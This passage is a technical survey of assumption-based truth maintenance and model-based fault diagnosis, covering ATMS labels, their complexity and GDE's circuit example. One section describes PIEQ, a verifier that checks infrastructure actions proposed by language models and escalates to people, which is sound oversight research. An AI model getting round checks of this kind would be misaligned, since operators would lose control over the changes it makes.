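- If the pump is off and the drain is blocked, the cellar is damp.
- If the drain is clear and it has rained, the cellar is damp.

Each of the three rules provides an explanation for the damp, but two of these explanations are longer than necessary. If the drain is blocked and it has rained, the cellar is damp whether or not the pump is running. If the drain is clear and it has rained, the cellar is also damp. Rain alone is therefore enough, although no rule states this. Apart from the useless explanation that the cellar is damp because it is damp, the CMS finds two simplest explanations. One is that it has rained, and the other is that the pump is off and the drain is blocked.

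Both explanations may be false. It may not have rained for weeks, and the water may come from a burst pipe that the rules don't mention. An explanation is "simplest" if no part of it would be enough by itself, which doesn't make it the most likely. In a dry month, the explanation with the pump and the drain may be the better guess.

Kean and Tsiknis (1990), in *Assumption Based Reasoning and Clause Management Systems*, define an explanation of a statement as a set of assumptions that is consistent with the known facts and, together with them, implies the statement. An ATMS label is a set of such explanations, limited to hypotheses that the designer has marked as assumptions. For the query w, a CMS with the five clauses above would return M, R, h and w itself as supports, but the label keeps only M and R because h and w are not marked as assumptions.

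A statement and its denial can both have explanations. When the archivist entered the port records under the assumption P, "Hale was in Lisbon" kept the label {{M}, {R}}, and "Hale was not in Lisbon" gained the label {{P}}. Kean and Tsiknis call a statement "agreeable" if it has an explanation and its denial has none. "Hale was in Lisbon" was agreeable until the port records were entered, but a user who looked only at its label would not notice the change.

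### What Horn clauses leave out

If all the clauses are Horn clauses, a program can find every symbol that follows from them and a given environment by applying the justifications forwards, one after another. The basic ATMS computes its labels this way. If another clause requires one of several symbols to be true, the program may also have to reason by cases, because forward steps alone may not find everything that follows.

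Suppose another of Hale's letters has a stamp that only the post offices in Lisbon and Porto used. Let A be the assumption that he posted it in Lisbon, B the assumption that he posted it in Porto, and c the conclusion that he posted it in Portugal. The clauses are A ∨ B, ¬A ∨ c and ¬B ∨ c. Resolving A ∨ B with ¬A ∨ c gives B ∨ c, and resolving that with ¬B ∨ c gives c. The conclusion needs no assumptions, so its correct label is {{}}.

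The basic ATMS can't accept A ∨ B, so it receives only the two justifications and gives c the label {{A}, {B}}. Each environment is sufficient for c, but the label wrongly implies that at least one of them is necessary. If the archivist doesn't know which city is right and so assumes neither A nor B, c is missing from her context, even though she knows that Hale posted the letter in Portugal.

The ATMS can record as a nogood that A and B exclude each other, but it cannot record that one of them must hold. The goal node in the three-variable puzzle collected complete combinations, but it did not let the program infer z = 1 after ruling out z = 0. Reiter and de Kleer repeat the puzzle with a CMS that receives clauses such as "z = 0 or z = 1". When one value clashes with the current choices, the other follows without a further choice, so the search needs 8 choices instead of 14.

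Negation causes a related difficulty because a justification only allows inference from its antecedents to its consequent, whereas a clause allows inference in any direction. Wotawa's coffee machine needed separate rules for reasoning backwards from the missing coffee. A CMS would need only the clause for the original rule, ¬Water ∨ ¬Beans ∨ ¬Request ∨ coffee, and the observation ¬coffee. Together they give ¬Water ∨ ¬Beans ∨ ¬Request. A query about ¬Beans then returns the support "Water and Request", the same label that Wotawa's backward rule produced for "no beans".

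When clauses of any kind are allowed, labels may also have to include negated assumptions. In an example adapted from Forbus and de Kleer, a post office in Gibraltar also used the stamp, and G is the assumption that Hale posted the letter there. The first clause then becomes A ∨ B ∨ G. The label of c is {{A}, {B}, {¬G}}, because ruling out Gibraltar is enough to place the letter in Portugal.

### Adding disjunction, negation and defaults

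De Kleer knew of these limits. His 1986 companion paper, *Extending the ATMS*, describes how the problem solver can state that at least one of a set of assumptions holds. The program then needs an extra inference rule to derive new nogoods. Suppose "A or B" is known, and {A, F} and {B, G} are nogoods. Whichever of A and B holds, F or G must be false, so {F, G} is also a nogood.

This rule solves the problem with the stamp if the program adds an assumption N that c is false. A and B each imply c, so {A, N} and {B, N} are both nogoods. The rule then makes {N} a nogood, so c can't be false. To express the negation of an assumption A, the program can create a second assumption A′, make {A, A′} a nogood and add the disjunction "A or A′".

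Applying the extra rule can take a lot of computation because the program has to consider every way of taking one nogood for each alternative. With three alternatives and ten relevant nogoods for each, there are 1,000 combinations, and every new nogood may create more. Programs therefore use shortcuts. Kean and Tsiknis object that de Kleer began with a restricted system and extended it with complicated heuristics, and that he regards choosing among them for a particular problem solver as an art. This undermines the idea of a TMS that works unchanged with any problem solver. Kean and Tsiknis would rather define the general system first and derive faster, specialised ones from it, so that a designer can measure what is lost with each restriction.

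The general system also takes a lot of computation. A CMS can store clauses as they arrive and compute answers when it receives a query, or it can compute all the prime implicates in advance and look up the answers. Reiter and de Kleer recommend storing the clauses unchanged if the problem solver will send many clauses but few queries. Computing everything in advance can produce enormous tables. Forbus and de Kleer describe a pressure regulator with five short equations about whether quantities rise, fall or stay the same. These yield 2,814 prime implicates, of which only 50 concern just the flow and the pressures at the two ends. Forbus and de Kleer consider a full CMS far too inefficient for most applications. Provan (1988) shows in *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems* that, for almost all sets of clauses, the work of finding minimal supports grows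 exponentially with the number of assumptions.

An ATMS can represent each default as an assumption, but it needs a different addition to handle defaults because its labels don't show which ones a program should adopt. Forbus and de Kleer use the example of a rumour about a man named Nixon who is both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not. The program assumes that this man exists, that he is a normal Quaker, and that he is a normal Republican. The three assumptions together form a nogood, but any two are consistent.

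Since a program should keep a default unless something rules it out, a solution is a consistent environment that would become inconsistent if any other assumption were added. This example has three solutions, one for each pair of assumptions. He may be an unusual Republican, he may be an unusual Quaker, or the rumour about him may be false. A goal node can't collect these solutions because whether an environment qualifies depends on which assumptions it *cannot* be combined with, and no justification can express that. The program needs a separate procedure to find them from the list of assumptions and the nogoods.

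### Correct relative to the record

The proofs about labels all start from the clauses the problem solver has reported. Reiter and de Kleer point out that practical considerations determine which conclusions the problem solver passes on. It may not have reported information that would simplify an explanation, or it may not have derived it yet.

Suppose the cataloguing program has recorded that every letter with a blue seal came from Hale's firm, and that a certain letter has a blue seal. It follows that this letter came from Hale's firm, but the conclusion has an empty label until the program, acting as the problem solver, applies the rule and reports the justification. The ATMS cannot apply the rule itself. *A Unifying Logical Framework for Reason Maintenance* describes the problem solver and the reason maintenance system in one formalism, which allows any logic instead of only propositional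 Horn clauses. This makes it possible to examine the reasoning of the whole system, but an ATMS still computes its labels from the steps it has received.

A missing justification leaves gaps in a label, and a false one can add environments that don't belong there. The label of Hale's presence in Lisbon includes {R} because the program supplied a justification that a genuine register with his signature places him in the city. Suppose the register is genuine, but a cousin with the same name signed it. Then R is true and the label meets all four of de Kleer's conditions, but Hale may have been in Cork.

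## How labels grow and how the growth is limited

A correct label can be too long to store. Suppose the archive wants to know whether Hale visited all twenty cities on a planned business tour. For each city it has an undated hotel register and an undated letter, and either would place him there if it dates from the tour. The program makes one assumption for each document, 40 in all. It needs 41 justifications, two for each city and one to combine the twenty results.

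Every environment that supports the completed tour has to contain either the register or the letter for each of the twenty cities, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them. All have exactly twenty assumptions, so none contains another and the minimality condition removes nothing. In general, if a conclusion needs k results and each can rest on either of two assumptions, its label has 2ᵏ environments. With forty cities, the label would have about 1.1 trillion environments, and their bit-vectors would take up about 18 terabytes.

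A person could state the same condition in one line: for every city, the register or the letter belongs to the tour. The label is long because it must list complete alternatives, which the program produces by multiplying out twenty short choices, as one multiplies out brackets in algebra.

### When a thousand assumptions are manageable

De Kleer nevertheless considers an ATMS practical with 1,000 assumptions, which allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ environments. The work depends on how many environments the program has to consider, and he gives two reasons why this number usually stays small. Labels leave out supersets of environments they already contain, and when most environments are inconsistent, small sets of assumptions are enough to show this. For example, a single nogood with two assumptions rules out a quarter of all environments.

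Suppose the registers come from one year and the letters from another, so a register and a letter can't both belong to the tour. This gives 20 × 20 = 400 nogoods with two assumptions each and leaves only two environments in the label, one with all the registers and one with all the letters. If the program adds the cities one at a time, it forms only four unions at each step and keeps two. If it combines all twenty results at once with the simple algorithm, it forms over a million unions and discards all but two.

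De Kleer's argument therefore presupposes that assumptions often conflict and that the conflicts show up in small sets. In the original tour no assumptions conflict, so there is nothing to prune. He adds that it is hard to force an ATMS to consider all 2ⁿ environments without doing about 2ⁿ work to set up the problem or choosing a problem with 2ⁿ solutions. Even if that is true, a program can run out of memory long before it has considered them all. The tour's label contains about a million environments, which is only about one in a million of the 2⁴⁰ possible.

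Small conflicts don't always help either. Provan discusses the parity problem, in which a program has to determine whether an odd number of variables have the value 1. If the variables are twenty switches that can each be on or off, the program can go through them in order and work out after each one whether the number switched on so far is odd or even. This takes four rules per switch and one for the start, 81 in all. The label of "the total is odd" then has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 environments, because half of all settings are odd and the answer can't be determined if any switch is left out. The small nogoods that prevent a switch from being both on and off don't rule out any of these settings. A TMS with a single current state can find one odd setting in time proportional to the number of switches.

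### How hard it is to compute a label

Provan's theorem states that the work grows exponentially for "almost all" sets of clauses. It covers all possible propositional expressions, whereas a basic ATMS uses only Horn clauses. Provan concludes that almost all problems will need a special encoding, but the theorem doesn't establish this for the Horn clauses that programs typically produce. However, the parity problem shows that even a short list of Horn clauses can cause explosive growth.

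The examples so far are slow because the answer itself is long, but the problem can be hard even when the program has to return only a small answer. In *Abductive and Default Reasoning*, Selman and Levesque (1990) proved that finding even one explanation built from a given set of assumptions is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Deciding whether any explanation contains a particular hypothesis is also NP-hard.

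Nogoods make it hard to find one environment for an ATMS node. Assuming everything produces a contradiction when there are nogoods, so a program has to choose which assumptions to leave out, and a bad choice may remove the support the conclusion needs. If there were no nogoods, the program could assume everything, check that the conclusion follows, and drop assumptions one by one until it could drop no more without losing the conclusion.

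Eiter and Makino, in *On Computing all Abductive Explanations*, show how much depends on the restriction to assumptions. For Horn clauses, they give an algorithm that lists every explanation of a symbol when explanations may contain any symbols at all. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the clauses and the list together, which disproved a conjecture by Selman and Levesque. The tasks compare as follows:

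| Task, given a set of Horn clauses | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find one explanation of a symbol, other than the symbol itself, using any symbols | Polynomial time |
| List all such explanations | Polynomial in the combined size of the clauses and the list |
| Find one explanation built only from given assumptions | NP-hard |
| List all explanations built only from given assumptions | Not polynomial in the combined size of the clauses and the list, unless P = NP |
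| Decide whether the denial of a symbol has an explanation built from unnegated symbols | NP-complete, even if the clauses contain no circles |

An ATMS label lists explanations built only from assumptions, so it belongs in the fourth row. Some of the hard cases in that row have only a few explanations, so even a short label can take a long time to compute.

Restricting how the justifications connect helps a single-state TMS more than an ATMS. Dechter, in *Structure-Driven Algorithms for Truth Maintenance*, considers networks in which at most one path joins any two points. A single-state TMS can perform its tasks on these networks in time proportional to the network's size. The ATMS task still takes exponential time, but the exponent is only the network's branching degree, the number of connections at a point. The tour has such a network, but twenty results meet at its conclusion, so the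 exponent is still large.

### Working on one combination at a time

A designer can reduce the number of environments by having the program explore fewer combinations of assumptions. De Kleer and Williams did this in 1986 by returning to backtracking. The problem solver lists the open choices, and the ATMS selects one assumption from each. A rule runs only if the statements it uses are consistent with this selection. If the selection proves inconsistent, the ATMS backtracks to another. The program no longer works on all solutions at once, but it keeps its nogoods and earlier results.

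Two years later, Forbus and de Kleer objected in *Focusing the ATMS* that consistency is too weak a test of what is worth doing. In their example, a program is helping to design a chip in CMOS, a common technology, when outside factors force a switch to gallium arsenide. The CMOS design is still consistent, so the program may keep developing it even though nobody needs it.

In their version, the problem solver chooses a focus environment, the set of assumptions behind its current task. A rule runs only if the statements it uses *follow from* the focus. If the focus becomes inconsistent, the ATMS notifies the problem solver, which decides what to do next. Restricting rules in this way also makes an ATMS usable when the number of possible inferences is infinite, as in searching for logical proofs. On six textbook proofs, the stricter condition made little difference compared with the consistency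 test. When Forbus and de Kleer added irrelevant assumptions to the same problems, their program ran exactly as many rules as before, whereas programs with the looser conditions wasted effort on the irrelevant material.

Focusing limits the justifications that reach the ATMS, but Forbus and de Kleer concede that label updates still spread through the entire database, whether or not they are relevant to the focus. They suggest postponing updates to labels that share no assumptions with the focus, though the bookkeeping might take more work than it saves. Provan makes a similar criticism of backtracking on the parity problem, arguing that it avoids constructing every solution but the ATMS still generates the full labels.

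With focusing, a label is still complete with respect to the recorded justifications, but the program never looks for some of the justifications outside the focus. If the archivist's program focuses on the registers, it may never read the letters, and the label won't show that the letters would have been enough to support the conclusion.

### Compressed labels and delayed updates

*CATMS* (DeCoste and Collins, 1991) shortens the labels themselves with a program that can turn a derived node into an assumption. In the tour, the program could treat each of the twenty results, such as "Hale was in Vienna", as an assumption. The label of the completed tour would then have a single environment with twenty members. A separate structure would store the 40 ways of deriving those members, such as deriving "Hale was in Vienna" from either the Vienna register or the Vienna letter.

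If the archivist asks whether ten particular registers and the letters from the other ten cities are enough, the program first expands this set by adding every assumption that follows from it, including all twenty cities. It then applies the usual subset test to the expanded set. This method depends on justifying assumptions, which de Kleer saw little sense in doing. DeCoste and Collins found that it worked well to create these extra assumptions whenever combining labels would otherwise produce more than about 50 unions.

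They tested the method with the Qualitative Process Engine, a program that predicts how physical systems can behave without using exact numbers. One test modelled liquid flowing between two containers, and the other modelled a mechanical linkage:

| | Containers, standard ATMS | Containers, compressed | Linkage, standard ATMS | Linkage, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average environments per label | 1.73 | 1.15 | 9.91 | 1.46 |
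| All environments created | 188 | 135 | 4,270 | 810 |
| Minimal nogoods | 66 | 36 | 402 | 90 |
| Running time in seconds | 36.4 | 33.5 | 479.9 | 244.4 |

In the linkage test, the average label shrank to just over a seventh of its former length, and the running time fell by about half. The containers' labels were already short, so there was little to gain. DeCoste and Collins expected larger time savings because their program did not yet use de Kleer's fast bit-vector operations.

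With compressed labels, the program has to expand the environment in each new query, so a standard ATMS may be faster if there are many different queries. A compressed label also leaves out the original assumptions. The label for the tour lists twenty cities but no documents, so to find every sufficient set of documents, the program has to convert it back into the million environments that compression avoided. DeCoste and Collins acknowledge that some programs, including one for diagnosing faults, need the full labels.

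Their program saves further work by delaying updates. When it receives a new justification or nogood, it waits to correct the affected environments until a query or another update needs the label. Until then, the label may contain redundant or inconsistent environments, so reading it directly instead of through the query procedure can return an uncorrected label.

A program can go further and store only the justifications. It can then quickly check whether a given set of documents is enough by starting from them and applying the justifications forwards. For the tour, this takes at most 41 steps, and a similar run shows whether the set leads to a contradiction. This check doesn't find all the sets that would be enough, so computing labels on demand avoids the explosion only if no one requests a long label.

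### PIEQ: a label with a fixed limit

A designer can also set a maximum length for labels and accept that some environments will be missing. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) does this in PIEQ, a system that checks actions proposed by language models before they change computer infrastructure. In the main example, a database's primary server stops responding. Promoting a replica is the right repair if the server has crashed, but if it is still running behind a network fault, promotion would leave the database with two primaries that accept conflicting changes.

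The assumptions in PIEQ are signed observations from monitoring equipment. A language model submits a derivation from some of these observations to a conclusion, and an ordinary program checks every step against rules written by the operators. If the derivation passes, its observations become an environment in the conclusion's label. PIEQ sets three limits:

- It uses at most 64 observations at a time, so each environment fits into one 64-bit word.
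- A derivation may rest on at most 6 observations.
- A label may contain at most 64 environments.

The limit on derivations would not be enough without the limit on labels. There are 74,974,368 ways to choose 6 observations from 64, and none of these sets contains another, so in principle a single minimal label could hold all of them.

Suppose a conclusion needs six facts, and either of two observations can establish each fact. Its label then has 2⁶ = 64 environments, the most PIEQ allows. If a third observation can also establish the sixth fact, there are 2⁵ × 3 = 96 environments. PIEQ keeps the first 64, ignores the other 32, and sets a flag to show that the label went over budget. If the conclusion needs a seventh fact with its own observations, every derivation rests on seven observations, and PIEQ rejects them all because the limit is six. Splitting the argument into smaller steps doesn't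 help, because PIEQ counts all the observations that a derivation ultimately rests on.

PIEQ therefore gives up completeness but keeps de Kleer's other three label properties. The environments in the label are still sufficient, minimal and free of known nogoods. He and Yu also prove a limited guarantee. Suppose a set of at most six true observations supports a conclusion, and its derivation arrives while the label still has room. If the operators' rules are correct, the label will always contain that set or a subset of it. Even a full label can accept a new environment that is a subset of an existing one, because PIEQ removes the larger one before counting the environments.

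The guarantee doesn't cover derivations that arrive after the label reaches its limit. In the example with 96 environments, suppose the first 64 all use one of the first two observations for the sixth fact. Both observations then turn out to be impossible, so PIEQ empties the label. The 32 environments with the third observation would still support the conclusion, but PIEQ never stored them. If they had arrived first, they would be in the label. A label with a fixed limit can therefore depend on the order of inputs, unlike a full ATMS label.

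In He and Yu's design, missing environments make PIEQ more cautious. To confirm the reason for an action, PIEQ can require several derivations that share no observations or sources of failure. Having several environments isn't enough, because they can overlap. If three derivations rest on observations 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3, any two share an observation, so PIEQ counts only one independent derivation. A missing environment can lower this count but not raise it.

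PIEQ also requires an action to be safe under every fault in the operators' model that the evidence hasn't ruled out. If the search for evidence against a network fault reaches a limit, PIEQ still treats that fault as possible. It then requests another measurement or refers the case to a person instead of promoting the replica.

This caution can block necessary repairs. In an early pilot with five models and 40 cases, strict checking allowed no unsafe actions, but it also blocked all 19 repairs that should have gone ahead. It rejected 140 of the 284 derivations submitted. He and Yu then allowed the models to correct the form of a rejected derivation and had PIEQ request measurements in unclear cases.

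A limit is less harmful when the program receives only relevant derivations. In another test, PIEQ's trusted component searched for derivations itself among 80 or more background rules, reached its limits, and approved none of eight cases. When an outside proposer searched backwards from the goal and submitted only what was needed, the same component checked the derivations in less than a third of a millisecond.

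### What a missing environment means

If a complete label does not cover a consistent environment, no recorded derivation leads from that environment to the conclusion. If the label has been truncated, such a derivation may exist but have been too long, or have arrived when the label was full. An empty label is therefore no longer enough reason to withdraw a conclusion, and a conclusion with only one environment in its label may have other supports. To check whether a particular set of assumptions is enough, the program has to apply the justifications forwards from that set, which is possible only if it has kept them.

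Dropping environments can also make comparisons between labels wrong. The labels in the Hale catalogue implied that Hale is in Lisbon in every context that includes the house purchase. Suppose a deed signed in Cork also supports the purchase, but the program has dropped that environment for lack of space. Comparing the labels would still imply that Hale is in Lisbon in every such context, although this is no longer true.

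Dropping nogoods is riskier than dropping environments from an ordinary label. If the program discards the nogood {M, S}, it may combine the envelope and the survey again and store the result as support for a new conclusion. Then even an environment listed in the label may be inconsistent.

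## Finding faulty assumptions in engineered devices

In fault diagnosis, the nogoods are the results the user wants. A diagnostic program assumes that every part of a device works, predicts how the device should behave, and labels each prediction with the parts it depends on. If a measurement contradicts a prediction, the parts in its label can't all be working, so they form a nogood. This technique, called model-based diagnosis, is the best-developed use of the ATMS. Its standard example is the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), a program that de Kleer and Williams built and described in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (1987).

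Earlier programs mostly looked for one broken part that would explain every symptom. GDE allows for any number of broken parts, which makes the search much larger because a device with n parts has 2ⁿ possible combinations of working and broken parts.

### Three multipliers and two adders

De Kleer and Williams's example is a circuit with the inputs a = 3, b = 2, c = 2, d = 3 and e = 3. Three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, compute the products x, y and z. Two adders, A1 and A2, add these products in pairs to give the outputs f and g. Each component's name also stands for the assumption that it works. Before anyone measures an output, GDE makes these predictions:

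| Component | What it should compute | Prediction | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | x = a × c | x = 6 | {M1} |
| M2 | y = b × d | y = 6 | {M2} |
| M3 | z = c × e | z = 6 | {M3} |
| A1 | f = x + y | f = 12 | {A1, M1, M2} |
| A2 | g = y + z | g = 12 | {A2, M2, M3} |

A technician then measures f = 10 and g = 12 at the outputs. The first reading contradicts the prediction f = 12, so at least one of A1, M1 and M2 must be faulty. De Kleer and Williams call the set {A1, M1, M2} a conflict. A conflict is an ordinary nogood whose assumptions are about components, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it is a conflict.

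So far GDE has found only what a technician would find by following the wires back from the wrong output. The other output is correct, and the technician might take this as evidence that A2, M2 and M3 all work. That would leave only A1 and M1 as suspects.

GDE finds a second conflict using the correct output, g = 12. It reasons backwards from the reading f = 10 through A1, then forwards through A2. If M1 works, x is 6, and if A1 works too, y must be 10 − 6 = 4. If M3 works, z is 6, and if A2 also works, g must be 4 + 6 = 10. But g is 12, so A1, A2, M1 and M3 can't all be working. A2 and M3 are connected to f only through the shared value y, so tracing back from f would never reach them.

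The adder cannot physically run in reverse, but the equation f = x + y still gives y when f and x are known. GDE applies each component's equation in every direction that yields a new value. After both readings, it has these predictions for the three products:

| Prediction | Label |
|---|---|
| x = 6 | {M1} |
| x = 4 | {A1, M2}, {A1, A2, M3} |
| y = 6 | {M2}, {A2, M3} |
| y = 4 | {A1, M1} |
| z = 6 | {M3}, {A2, M2} |
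| z = 8 | {A1, A2, M1} |

Each product has two incompatible values. The predictions f = 12 and g = 10 have lost their labels because the readings contradict them.

### From conflicts to diagnoses

A diagnosis is a set of components whose failure would be consistent with everything observed if all the others work. It must include at least one component from every conflict. GDE builds its diagnoses as conflicts arrive. Before the first measurement, the simplest diagnosis is the empty set, meaning that nothing is wrong. The conflict {A1, M1, M2} rules that out, and the simplest diagnoses become {A1}, {M1} and {M2}.

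The second conflict, {A1, A2, M1, M3}, contains A1 and M1 but not M2. GDE therefore keeps {A1} and {M1}, and extends {M2} with each member of the new conflict in turn. Two of the extended sets, {A1, M2} and {M1, M2}, contain a diagnosis that GDE already has, so it drops them. Four minimal diagnoses remain:

| Minimal diagnosis | How it could produce f = 10 and g = 12 |
|---|---|
| {A1} | All three products are 6, but A1 adds 6 and 6 to get 10 |
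| {M1} | M1 gives 4 instead of 6, so f = 4 + 6 |
| {A2, M2} | M2 gives 4, so f = 6 + 4, and A2 adds 4 and 6 to get 12 |
| {M2, M3} | M2 gives 4 and M3 gives 8, so f = 6 + 4 and g = 4 + 8 |

In the last two cases, a second fault hides the effect of the first on g, so a correct output doesn't prove that the components producing it work. If the technician knew that only one component was faulty, that component would have to belong to both conflicts, so it would be A1 or M1.

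Any set that contains a minimal diagnosis is also a diagnosis, since GDE makes no assumption about how a faulty component behaves. Of the 32 combinations of working and broken components, 27 remain possible after both readings. The second reading eliminated only one combination, the failure of M2 alone, but that was one of the three most likely.

In the same year and the same issue of the same journal, Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, gave these ideas a general logical form. He had worked on them independently. His theory starts from a system description SD, a finite set of components and a set of observations OBS. The description states how each component behaves unless it is abnormal, which Reiter writes as AB(c) for a component c. The main definitions are:

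- **Conflict set.** A set C of components is a conflict set if SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∈ C} is inconsistent. In other words, the observations rule out that all of C is normal.
- **Diagnosis.** A set Δ of components is a diagnosis if SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∉ Δ} is consistent, and no proper subset of Δ has this property. Reiter thus reserves the word for what de Kleer and Williams would call a minimal diagnosis.
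- **Hitting set.** A set H is a hitting set for a collection of sets if H contains at least one member of each and nothing from outside the collection. It is minimal if no proper subset is also a hitting set.

Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets for the conflict sets. A diagnosis Δ must contain at least one member of every conflict set, because otherwise the components outside Δ would include a whole conflict set and could not consistently all be declared normal. A program needs only the minimal conflict sets, because any set that hits those also hits their supersets.

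If we treat "this component works" as a default, like the defaults in the Nixon example, each minimal diagnosis corresponds to one solution, which contains every component not in the diagnosis. For the diagnosis {A1}, the solution is {A2, M1, M2, M3}.

The definitions apply beyond circuits. Reiter's examples include a rule that an adult's heart beats between 70 and 90 times a minute unless it is abnormal. His published procedure for finding the hitting sets had a mistake that could make it miss some diagnoses. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson (1989) fixed the procedure in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*.

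### Choosing the next measurement

To decide among the four diagnoses, the technician can measure x, y or z. GDE recommends the measurement that should leave the least uncertainty about which diagnosis is right.

This requires the probability that each component fails, which de Kleer and Williams set at 0.01. It also assumes that components fail independently. The probability that nothing is wrong starts at 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. After both readings, {A1} and {M1} each have a probability of 0.478. {A2, M2} and {M2, M3} each have a probability of about 0.005 because they require two failures.

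GDE measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th diagnosis and the sum includes the larger diagnoses. Entropy is highest when all diagnoses are equally likely and zero when one is certain. GDE calculates the expected entropy after each possible measurement and converts it to a score, where lower is better and 1 means that the measurement would reveal nothing.

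The labels show which diagnoses predict which values of x and y. If only A1 is faulty, M1 works and x is 6. If only M1 is faulty, A1 and M2 work and x is 4. Summing over all the diagnoses, GDE gives x = 6 a probability of about 0.50 and x = 4 about 0.49. But both {A1} and {M1} predict y = 6, so that value has a probability of about 0.99, and y = 4 has 0.01.

When every diagnosis predicts a definite value, the expected fall in entropy equals the entropy of the possible readings:

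- For x, it is −(0.50 ln 0.50 + 0.49 ln 0.49) ≈ 0.70, which gives a cost of about 0.30. A small correction for diagnoses that predict no value of x, such as {A1, M1}, brings the cost to 0.28.
- For y, it is −(0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01) ≈ 0.06, which gives a cost of 0.94.

GDE therefore recommends x. The measurement of z is even less useful than that of y, with a cost of 0.97.

De Kleer and Williams continue the example with a pair of faults to which GDE assigns a low probability. M2's product is 2 too low, and A2's sum is 2 too high. Measuring x gives 6, which raises the probability of {A1} to 0.942, although A1 works perfectly. Measuring y now scores 0.90, where lower is better, and seems hardly worthwhile. But y turns out to be 4, which proves that M2 is faulty and that it can't be the only faulty component. Finally, measuring z gives 6, which raises the probability of {A2, M2} to 0.970.

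De Kleer and Williams suggest that a technician could stop searching once a diagnosis reaches a probability threshold such as 0.9, or a higher one if a mistake would be serious. In their own example, a technician using a threshold of 0.9 would have stopped at A1, replaced a working adder, and found that f was still 10. The probabilities were correct given the failure rates, but this was one of the rare cases in which such a likely diagnosis is wrong.

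The failure rates can also change which measurement is best. Suppose four inverters, which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, are connected in a row and the final output is wrong. If all are equally likely to fail, the best place to measure is the middle, which GDE gives a score of 0.31, against 0.45 and 0.44 for the points on either side (lower is better). If the first inverter has a failure probability of 0.025 instead of 0.01, the best place to measure is just after that inverter.

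GDE looks only one measurement ahead because planning the best whole sequence would take too much computation. It derives the probability of each symptom under each fault from the circuit, so it does not need a separate table of these probabilities. De Kleer and Williams contrast this with medical diagnosis, where a program with just 10 hypotheses and 5 yes-or-no tests could need 2,420 conditional probabilities.

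### What the method needs

GDE works well on this circuit because it has a complete list of the components and a trusted model of each, and every fault it has to find is in a component. De Kleer and Williams presume that the models are right, so GDE attributes every discrepancy to the device. They point out that a scientist testing a theory does the reverse, taking the observed behaviour as given and looking for the mistake in the model. The same program could do either job, but it cannot tell from the discrepancy alone whether the device or the model is wrong.

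The model needs to cover only correct behaviour. GDE does not need a list of the ways a multiplier can break, so it can find a fault that nobody has seen before. Jackson (1989) notes in *Applications of nonmonotonic logic to diagnosis* that this is an advantage over programs that rely on human experts' experience. Such programs store rules that lead from typical symptoms to typical faults, and someone has to collect new rules for each device.

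The method also depends on the technician being able to read the outputs directly, compare them with exact predictions, and easily measure points inside the circuit. Without those internal measurements, all four minimal diagnoses would have remained. De Kleer and Williams also assume that measuring a value doesn't disturb the device and that a component's behaviour doesn't change over time. The second assumption excludes circuits with memory and loose contacts that fail only now and then. A language-model agent may meet none of these conditions.

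If GDE's predictions are merely incomplete, it finds fewer conflicts and so rules out fewer diagnoses, but it doesn't rule out a correct one. Suppose the model lacks the wire from M2 to A2. GDE then lacks one of A2's inputs, so it can't predict g and misses the second conflict. It is left with the diagnoses {A1}, {M1} and {M2}, even though M2 would need a second fault to explain the readings.

A connection that changes the values is more harmful. Suppose all five components work, but through a wiring mistake M1 receives b instead of a. M1 correctly multiplies 2 by 2, so x = 4, f = 10 and g = 12. The outputs f and g are the same as before, and GDE recommends measuring x. When the technician reads 4, {M1} becomes a conflict on its own, and every remaining diagnosis includes M1. The technician replaces M1, which was working, and x is still 4. More measurements would not help, because none of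 the 32 combinations of working and faulty components describes a wiring mistake.

Jackson observes that GDE, like the earlier program DART, assumes that the connections are sound. A designer can relax this by treating the soundness of each connection as a further assumption. If W is the assumption that M1 receives a, the label of x = 6 becomes {M1, W}, and the reading x = 4 makes {M1, W} a conflict. The technician then knows to check the wire. Any such extra assumption requires the designer to foresee the mistake, and many mistakes are possible. The circuit has ten points, counting inputs, products and outputs, so a stray drop of solder could join any of 45 pairs.

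Sometimes the observations do show that the description is wrong. Reiter showed that a diagnosis exists only if the system description is consistent with the observations when nothing is assumed about which components work. Suppose the description states as a fact that M1's output and A1's first input are the same point, but the technician reads 6 at one end of the wire and 4 at the other. No combination of faulty components can explain this, so there is no diagnosis, and in an ATMS the empty environment becomes a nogood. The wiring mistake at M1 produces no such contradiction, because a broken M1 would explain the resulting observations just as well.

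### Results from recent research

Programs still commonly find the minimal conflicts first and then compute their hitting sets, as *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (2026) describes. The number of possible diagnoses grows as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of components. De Kleer and Williams expected the work in practice to grow with the square or cube of n, because one, two or three faults usually explain the symptoms, but they knew that the worst case was exponential. Reiter had argued that logic solvers were too slow to search for diagnoses directly, without finding conflicts first. Solvers have improved so much that direct search is now competitive, according to *The DX Competition 2025 and Its Benchmarks* (Pill, Jung and colleagues, 2025).

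The method also works on software, with program statements as the components and failed tests as the observations. *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2025) describes a short program that should print the largest of three numbers but has mistakes in all three of its conditions. An older tool, BugAssist, diagnoses each failed test separately and picks the most frequent diagnosis. For this program, it picks the line that reads the input and one of the lines that print the answer. If those two lines could do anything, they would explain every failure, but repairing them wouldn't fix the program. Another tool, SNIPER, combines the separate diagnoses in every possible way and produces 1,297 combined diagnoses, including the right one.

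Orvalho and colleagues put all the failed tests into a single logical formula, so a diagnosis must explain all of them at once. On two collections of C programs, their tool, CFaults, located faults in 31 per cent more programs than BugAssist and 36 per cent more than SNIPER. On a standard set of digital circuits, CFaults was generally slower than the best available competitor and located faults in 6 per cent fewer circuits.

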